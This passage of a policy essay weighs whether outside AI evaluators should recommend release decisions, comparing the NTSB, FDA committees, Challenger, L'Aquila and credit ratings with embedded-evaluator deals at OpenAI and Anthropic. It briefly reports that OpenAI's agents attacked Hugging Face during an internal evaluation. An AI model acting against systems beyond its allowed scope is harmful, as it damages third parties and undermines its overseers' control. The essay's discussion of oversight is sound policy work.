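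Mileti and Sorensen dismissed the "cry wolf" effect as a myth. About 70% of hurricane evacuation warnings turned out to be false alarms, yet people still left when told to, as long as there was a sound scientific reason for both the warning and the false alarm. If this held for AI, evaluators could keep their influence even if most models they objected to never caused a disaster. But Simmons and Sutter's later paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Hurricanes may be different because people who evacuated needlessly can see the damage in the next county. A company that ignores an evaluator's advice and has no disaster sees no comparable evidence that the danger was real.

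This research supports giving instructions, but it doesn't settle who should give them. In the systems Mileti and Sorensen describe, scientists detect the hazard and emergency managers turn that information into recommended actions. The public also needs instructions partly because people don't know what would keep them safe, whereas an AI company already knows how to withhold a model. The company is more likely to learn something from narrower advice, such as which safeguard to repair and how to test the repair.

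### What officials and managers want from advisers

Warnings to governments are closer to an evaluator's work than warnings to the public. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied how analysts, diplomats, journalists and campaigners tried to warn Western governments and international organisations about conflicts, including those in Rwanda in 1994 and Ukraine in 2014. They attributed a warning's success or failure to the type of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person warning and the person warned, whereas writers on the subject usually blame leaders for not wanting to listen. Their cases cannot show how much a recommendation adds to a warning, because diplomats and campaigners differ in access and reputation even when they give the same advice.

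Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared reactions to four kinds of advice:

- a recommendation to choose a particular option;
- a recommendation to avoid a particular option;
- information about the options;
- a recommendation about how to make the decision.

According to The Psychologist, people generally wanted information about the options, and welcomed being told which one to choose only in certain circumstances, such as when they had asked an expert for advice. Dalal and Bonaccio suggested that advisers who make a recommendation should at least provide information with it, though they wanted more research on how far their results apply in real life.

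These results measure what people like, and someone can resent advice and still take it. But they suggest that what the evaluator was asked matters. A company that hires an evaluator has asked for expert help, but often only with a technical question, and may not welcome an opinion on whether to launch.

### The transport safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes to whoever is best placed to make them, such as a regulator, manufacturer or trade union, but it cannot order anyone to act. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* calls these recommendations the board's "most important product". The board also campaigns for them, and NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists "advocating for implementation"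 as part of its mission.

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets the Secretary of Transportation reject a recommendation but requires a reply within 90 days. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free database. The department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) also requires officials to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and regularly update the board on recommendations that are still open.

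The board's advice can be very specific, as it was after a seaplane crash in September 2022. A DHC-3 Otter dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the tail, which had let a nut unscrew in flight. After the board's recommendations, the manufacturer told mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they took the mechanism apart, warned operators about unapproved seals and rewrote its assembly instructions. The board closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. It says closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

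The board's overall record looks good. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations because the recipient's response was acceptable and 9 because it was not. Most of these were issued in earlier years, so comparing the 67 with the 131 recommendations issued in 2025 would not give an adoption rate. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported a success rate of almost 82%, but the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations at that point and has now issued more than 15,800. Pimentel reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, says it and the board agree about 80% of the time on what to do.

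Journalists who counted differently reached less favourable conclusions. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* looked at 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had either ended in a response the board considered unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The Federal Railroad Administration did far worse, acting on only 5 of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's findings reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Both regulators belong to the Department of Transportation, so both have the same duty to reply.

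None of these figures measures influence. The manufacturer of the Otter had strong reasons to improve its manual after ten deaths, whatever the board advised. The board also makes most of its recommendations after an accident, when recipients are under the most pressure to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. About six weeks later the board issued urgent recommendations about the airspace, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The board's final report, a year after the collision, contained 50 more. Six months after that report, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, complained about the lack of progress on them. Public attention and the number and difficulty of the later recommendations may each explain part of the difference.

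AI evaluators who advise on a release have to persuade people before anything has gone wrong. On this evidence, that should be harder.

### Drug advisory committees

Advice on new drugs comes before the decision and often concerns a yes-or-no question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote. The meeting is normally public and the vote does not bind the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of its drug committees from 2010 to 2021. More than half included a vote on a new drug, with these results:

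| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes because later votes on the same drugs replaced them. The agency's action matched the committee's advice 88% of the time when votes on new uses and safety measures are also counted.

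After an unfavourable vote, approval was more often delayed than permanently refused. Among drugs the agency eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Many companies probably used that time to gather new evidence, so an approval years later does not mean the agency overruled its advisers. But the agency rarely asked the committee to look at the new evidence.

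The choice of date also explains an apparent contradiction between studies. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covers 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, reports that the agency departed from the advice 22% of the time and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues found the agency more lenient. But after one year, their figures include 22 drugs not approved despite a favourable vote and 8 approved despite an unfavourable one, so the agency was stricter in 73% of the disagreements, almost the same as in the earlier study. By November 2022 those numbers were 5 and 20, so the agency was more lenient in most of the disagreements.

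How much of the 88% is influence? It could be none. Suppose the agency and the committee never communicated, and each independently reached the right answer 94% of the time. They would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89%

Daval and colleagues suggest that when the agency and its advisers agree, the advisers may have persuaded the agency, they may have predicted what it was going to do, or the agency may have organised the committee to favour the decision it wanted. The earlier study found that the agency was more likely to disagree with a divided committee, which doesn't help to choose between these explanations. Officials may give less weight to a narrow vote, but a narrow vote is also a sign of ambiguous evidence, on which people disagree anyway.

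The agency's own behaviour is the best evidence that votes matter to it. It publicly cites favourable votes to support its decisions. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a nearly unanimous vote against, and the resulting criticism damaged its reputation. It also reduced the number of meetings it held from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, takes this decline as a sign that officials are strategic about when they seek advice. Daval and colleagues mention more innocent possible explanations, such as the cost of preparing a meeting.

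### The argument over voting

Aduhelm also set off a dispute about whether the committees should vote at all. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, wanted fuller discussion and less attention to the outcome. He disliked what he called "gladiator votes", in which a complicated meeting comes down to yes or no on one question. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* cited a meeting about opioids as an example of the difficulties a panel has when it doesn't vote.

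In February 2024, other officials at the agency defended voting because it made clear what a committee had concluded, according to RAPS (2024). Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, wanted the agency to keep its voting questions and perhaps add more. In Citeline's *Advisory Committees*, consumer and industry representatives both support the vote as a way to hold the agency to account, and there are calls for the agency to explain publicly why it has gone against advice. That would be much like the transport department's existing duty to reply.

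The Trump administration went further than Califf. George Tidmarsh, then the agency's chief drug regulator, said he would rather have committees study how to evaluate a type of drug than vote on a single product, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency held only seven meetings in 2025 and went against the committee after three of them (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven meetings are too few to establish a change, since three or more disagreements would have about a 9% chance of occurring at the old rate.

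Votes on drugs resumed in April 2026, and one of them illustrates Califf's complaint. A panel voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, but the vote alone doesn't show how the panel reached its decision. In McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer regulator, says the panel became fixated on whether patients lived longer. The trial was not large enough to show that, and the agency had asked about a different kind of benefit. Singh would have liked the panel to discuss how to design better trials.

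A vote alone also doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Two FDA panel votes in 2026 counted as endorsements. In June, a panel unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had earlier declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, another panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides, despite little good evidence that they were safe or effective, according to Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

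A go/no-go judgment on an AI model would have the same weakness. But most of the arguments against bare votes support publishing the reasons and evidence alongside the vote, as Dalal and Bonaccio advised. Abolishing the vote would remove the only part of the meeting that is easy to compare with what the agency does next.

### The launch of Challenger

In January 1986, managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, reversed their own engineers' advice against launching Challenger. The engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the evening before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol had recommended that NASA wait until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

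NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center strongly objected to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

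The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the original recommendation. That recommendation had named a clear action, but it had to reach those officials through the same people at Marshall who were pressing Thiokol to change it.

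The engineers' evidence was stronger than it looked that evening. The discussion covered only the flights with O-ring damage, which included warm days as well as cold ones. The commission later looked at every flight and found damage on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, compared with 3 of 20 at higher temperatures. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. A better presentation of the findings might have helped as much as a firmer recommendation.

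One disaster can't show how often managers overrule sound advice, because few people hear of rejected warnings when no harm follows. If Challenger had landed safely, hardly anyone would have heard of the recommendation not to launch.

### METR's advice on gpt-oss

The most detailed public record of a company's response to an AI evaluator's advice concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what criminals could achieve by retraining it. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method beforehand.

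OpenAI set the limits of the review. METR could suggest better ways to draw out dangerous abilities and additional tests, but only if OpenAI could carry out the suggestions within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. METR (2025) counts how many OpenAI implemented:

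| Type of recommendation | High-urgency | All |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as carried out. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as most urgent and three of the other eleven. METR's priorities may have influenced OpenAI, or both may have independently thought the same problems were important.

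Several of the changes involved ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not beaten human experts, so the result could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" risk. An older version of the test had overstated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also gave gpt-oss extra training on laboratory instructions into which o3 had inserted errors. METR had also asked how often the model refused requests before and after the retraining. OpenAI responded with graphs for a version trained only to stop refusing and details of that training. It also described the skills and resources it assumed an attacker would have.

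OpenAI did not fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. It first told METR that it used a "holistic process" that considered test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not disclose them. It did explain why it used ProtocolQA, and METR classed the recommendation as partly addressed. OpenAI gave METR reasons for the other refusals and listed its responses in the document that accompanied the model.

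This is better evidence of influence than an adoption rate, because METR had seen a draft of OpenAI's paper before making its recommendations and could compare it with the published version. Readers can't make this comparison. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, and it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. Other reviewers had also advised OpenAI, so METR may not be responsible for all the improvements.

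The recommendations were about methods, and the record does not show whether any of them could have changed the release. METR published its account 11 weeks after the model came out, too late for public pressure to affect the decision.

### Specific advice and a required reply

The advice that recipients adopted was usually specific enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. An outsider can check, for example, whether a manufacturer has told mechanics to replace the lock ring. In the transport and gpt-oss cases, recipients also responded to each recommendation, whether or not they were required to, and the public could eventually read the result. Thiokol's engineers gave equally specific advice, but in private, and the officials with the final say never had to respond to it.

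A specific recommendation and a public reply are still not enough to ensure that a decision changes, as the railway regulator's 5 out of 81 shows. But a reply at least lets outsiders see what the recipient refused and why. Before a test begins, AI companies could promise to answer each recommendation publicly before they release the model. If OpenAI had made that promise and AISI had advised delaying GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to explain publicly why it was going ahead.

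Whether a recommendation is followed probably depends more on its cost than on procedure. A lock ring is cheap, and OpenAI had ruled out any suggestion that would take more than 14 business days. Withholding a model for several months could cost a company far more. Drug committees do give advice this expensive, and the FDA usually follows it for at least a year, but the agency earns nothing from selling the drug. An AI company that followed such advice would give up its own revenue.

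## Who answers for the decision, and who controls the evaluator

Evaluators who recommend decisions can influence outcomes that they don't have to answer for. If a company follows advice to withhold a model, it loses revenue, but the evaluator loses nothing. If the model was harmless, its would-be users also miss out on something useful, and they can't hold the evaluator to account. An evaluator who wrongly recommends release faces little more accountability, because the company made the decision.

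A company can also use a favourable recommendation to spread the blame. If the release causes harm, the company can say it followed independent advice, and the evaluator can say the company was free to ignore it. Both would be right, and nobody would accept responsibility for the harm. This excuse is harder for OpenAI to use because it describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the tests under its own Preparedness Framework.

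Evaluators who only report findings can disclaim responsibility for any outcome. AISI has said since 2023 that it is not responsible for release decisions. Disclaiming responsibility is reasonable when the company has understood the findings, but less so when the evaluator sees the company misrepresent them and says nothing.

Making evaluators pay for their mistakes would not necessarily improve their advice. Suppose a wrongful release is 9 times as bad for the public as a wrongful delay, so that a company should withhold any model with more than a 10% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the evaluator would suffer a tenth of the damage from a wrongful release, through lawsuits and lost reputation, but only a hundredth of the damage from a wrongful delay, because few people notice benefits they never had. If a wrongful delay costs the public 1 unit, the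 evaluator's own losses are 0.9 for a wrongful release and 0.01 for a wrongful delay. With p as the chance of serious harm, it would protect itself by objecting whenever

0.9p > 0.01(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1.1%

This evaluator would oppose many releases that the public would be better off having.

### The L'Aquila trial

In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter over what they had told the public, or failed to tell it, before an earthquake. Small tremors had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March 2009 the scientists met there as members of a national commission on major risks, with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department. They considered a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule one out.

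De Bernardinis had already said in a television interview that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. This claim had no good scientific basis. When the reporter suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that some of the victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor but stayed at home because they felt reassured.

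All seven defendants received six-year sentences. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and for giving residents incomplete and misleading information. Many news reports said instead that the court had punished the scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. The head of the risk commission at the time of the verdict resigned in protest, saying that experts could not give calm advice under such a threat.

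In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. De Bernardinis, the official who had turned an uncertain assessment into public reassurance, remained convicted for some of the deaths, but the court reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later, leaving him the only person held criminally liable.

The scientists had not advised anyone to stay indoors, so limiting themselves to an assessment did not keep them out of court. But their acquittal depended on separating what they had said from what De Bernardinis had said. An AI evaluator could face a similar problem. Suppose it reports that it found no universal jailbreak in two days, and the company announces that independent experts have confirmed its safeguards. By the reasoning of the appeal, the company should answer for that announcement. The evaluator should still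 correct it, and can do so only if its contract lets it speak publicly. (Other countries' courts would apply different law, and few treat careless advice as a crime.)

### Who pays

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They don't tell investors whether to buy it, so a rating is closer to a risk judgment than to a recommendation. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

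Moody's began charging issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's, which allowed a useful comparison. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that during those years Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match. The increase came among bonds with the greatest conflict of interest, which were those that would bring in higher fees or were of lower quality. This is good evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, though it doesn't prove that the higher ratings were wrong.

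The agencies' worst failure was their rating of the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, but also faulty models and too few staff, so changing who paid would not have fixed everything.

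In 2010 Congress made credit rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in certain offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Sales of some securities stalled, and the Securities and Exchange Commission quickly allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. AI evaluators are much smaller than Moody's and far less able to afford a lawsuit, so similar liability might lead them to stop doing evaluations.

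Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator looks more promising. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in who paid.

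### Access as payment

Several AI evaluators take no money from the companies they examine, but they still depend on those companies for access. Return to the evaluator who would object to any model with more than a 1.1% chance of causing serious harm. Suppose objecting would also cost it access to the company's next model, and it values that access at 0.3 units. It now objects only if

0.9p > 0.01(1 − p) + 0.3, which is the same as p > 34%

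This evaluator was too strict because it feared blame, but fear of losing access makes it far too lenient. The same pressure can affect an evaluator's findings, for example by leading it to describe a dangerous result more gently.

METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this kind of pressure. They investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. According to Reuters, they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

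OpenAI also controlled how much the researchers saw. Their planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

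Evaluators may also need permission to publish. METR (2026) disclosed in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 came from an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the text, though METR approved the final version.

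An evaluator that depends on a developer can still criticize it publicly. METR published its view that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one example, and readers cannot compare it with the criticisms that evaluators chose not to publish.

### What embedded evaluators asked for

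In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting embedded evaluators publish key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". On 18 September, evaluators and other researchers responded with their own conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on the findings. They also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

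OpenAI set out its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles include time to fix problems before findings are published. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for advice against a launch, which is useless if it appears after the launch.

The negotiations were harder than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, it said, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over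 the full text of reports and said it only redacted confidential information. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But a trade secret, such as how a company trains a model, may also be the evidence that the model is dangerous.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

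- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
- Those in the third have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

Six METR staff are in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Tiers let a company get to know an evaluator before sharing secrets with it, but they also give a new evaluator a reason to please the company that decides whether it moves up.

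OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares the evaluators' demands with the terms of three agreements.

| | Access | Talking to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Candid and one-to-one | Full editorial control, with temporary redactions for a few purposes |
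| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | Approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
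| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | Approved staff | Editorial control, but redactions and no results about internal-only models |

Under the rule Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish anything based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. These explanations help readers judge how much weight to give a report, though readers still don't learn what the employee said.

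Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how publication rules can affect a recommendation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and pays for computing. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so it could not use those results to argue publicly against a launch until after the launch. But it can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's structure, says this committee supposedly has the power to halt a release. Private advice to the committee could therefore matter more than a public report, but outsiders might never learn whether the committee followed it.

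Critics said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to work more closely with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise.

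### Commercial ties

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. This appears to break the open letter's condition on other commercial business. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a harsh report could also hurt its joint business with Anthropic.

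Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to contract work than to an independent assessment. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Protecting evaluators from retaliation does not protect the employees who talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

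According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals "pretextual".

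OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on X, OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

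The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to describe the breach without revealing the secrets. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators may become less candid, whatever the reason for the dismissals. The three researchers said this was already happening.

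California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients. An employee who wants legal protection therefore has more reason to go to the attorney general than to an outside evaluator such as METR.

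### What outsiders deliver under the law

The European Union's AI Act separates the experts who warn of a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it. Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, but it need not say what the Commission should do. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it. If necessary, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission these enforcement powers from 2 August 2026.

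An alert is a risk judgment, but the panel would send one only if it thought the Commission should look into the model. That makes an alert very close to a recommendation, even though it doesn't name an action. The Commission can still choose to do nothing. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve each model before release, so a model may already be in use when an alert arrives.

SB 53 requires less of outside evaluators. Large developers must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk and report how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing each new advanced model. A developer could truthfully report that it used none. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the evaluator has no duty to submit anything to the state.

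State senator Jerry McNerney proposed a much stronger role for outsiders in SB 813, a California bill. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would still have decided whether to release a model, but if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also the kind of legal cover that makes favourable recommendations dangerous. Certifiers competing for customers would have been tempted to be generous, as the rating agencies were.

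As introduced, another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to join a public register and let people report auditors' misconduct to the state. Its main contribution would have been to make someone other than the client responsible for overseeing auditors. It would not have given auditors a say over releases.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". According to Reuters, the one-page document does not say how the reviews should work. Companies can therefore choose their evaluators, negotiate the terms and decide what to do with the results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its November agreements as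 support for its commitments under the accord.

Companies can still be sued. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Such lawsuits can make a company answer for its decisions even if no one advised it beforehand, but they usually come after the damage.

### Power to block a release

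The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the state to be able to stop a dangerous model before its release. In its 2024 essay, it argued that Britain's voluntary system had two failings. Three of the four main developers had reportedly not given AISI the early access it had asked for, and AISI could do nothing to a company that shared its model and then ignored the results. The institute compared this to testing new drugs by standards the drug company had written, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

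It therefore proposed legal powers for AISI and other regulators to demand access to models, training data and documentation, to set conditions on a release and to block models that appear too unsafe. It said that access to a market of nearly 70 million people would give Britain some leverage, though it preferred joint action with the United States and the EU. An effective system would probably cost more than £100 million a year, and industry might have to pay through fees or a levy. A compulsory levy would make the evaluator less dependent on companies than an ordinary contract would, because a company could not withhold the money after an unfavourable result.

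The institute's own criticism of AI tests is also an objection to its proposal. It wrote that developers can train models to do well on known tests, and that small changes to a product can override its safety features. It also pointed out that regulators usually know how people will use a drug or a car engine, while a general-purpose AI model can end up in thousands of products. A regulator relying on such tests might approve a dangerous model or block a useful one on poor evidence. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reports that the institute later asked the government to settle who decides what "safe AI" means. Without an answer, the officials running the tests would have to make that choice themselves.

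Weak tests are a stronger reason to avoid certifying models as safe than to rule out all power to block releases. Even with weak tests, a regulator could hold back a model like GPT-5.5 until someone had checked its repaired safeguards.

A regulator might also be too cautious, for the same reason as the evaluator in the first calculation. Voters and newspapers can identify the victims of a model that officials approved, but they seldom notice the people whom a delayed model would have helped. Parliament could at least expose this bias by requiring the regulator to publish its estimates of the harm from approving a model and the harm from delaying it, and by letting companies appeal.

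Controlling releases would also not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a ban on public release would not have prevented the attack. A British ban would not stop a launch in another country either. Once a company has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall every copy. The power to block releases would need to come with rules on how companies train and use models internally, and with agreements between governments.

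Giving AISI the blocking power would turn an evaluator into the decision-maker. Companies might then share less than they do under the voluntary system, although a legal right of access would limit how much they could hide. AISI's testers might also slant their findings to support a decision the institute had already made, as Kent feared analysts would if they worked for policymakers. Parliament could avoid this by giving the power to a separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser. AISI could then publicly recommend a delay, and the regulator would have to answer to Parliament and the courts for accepting or rejecting the advice.
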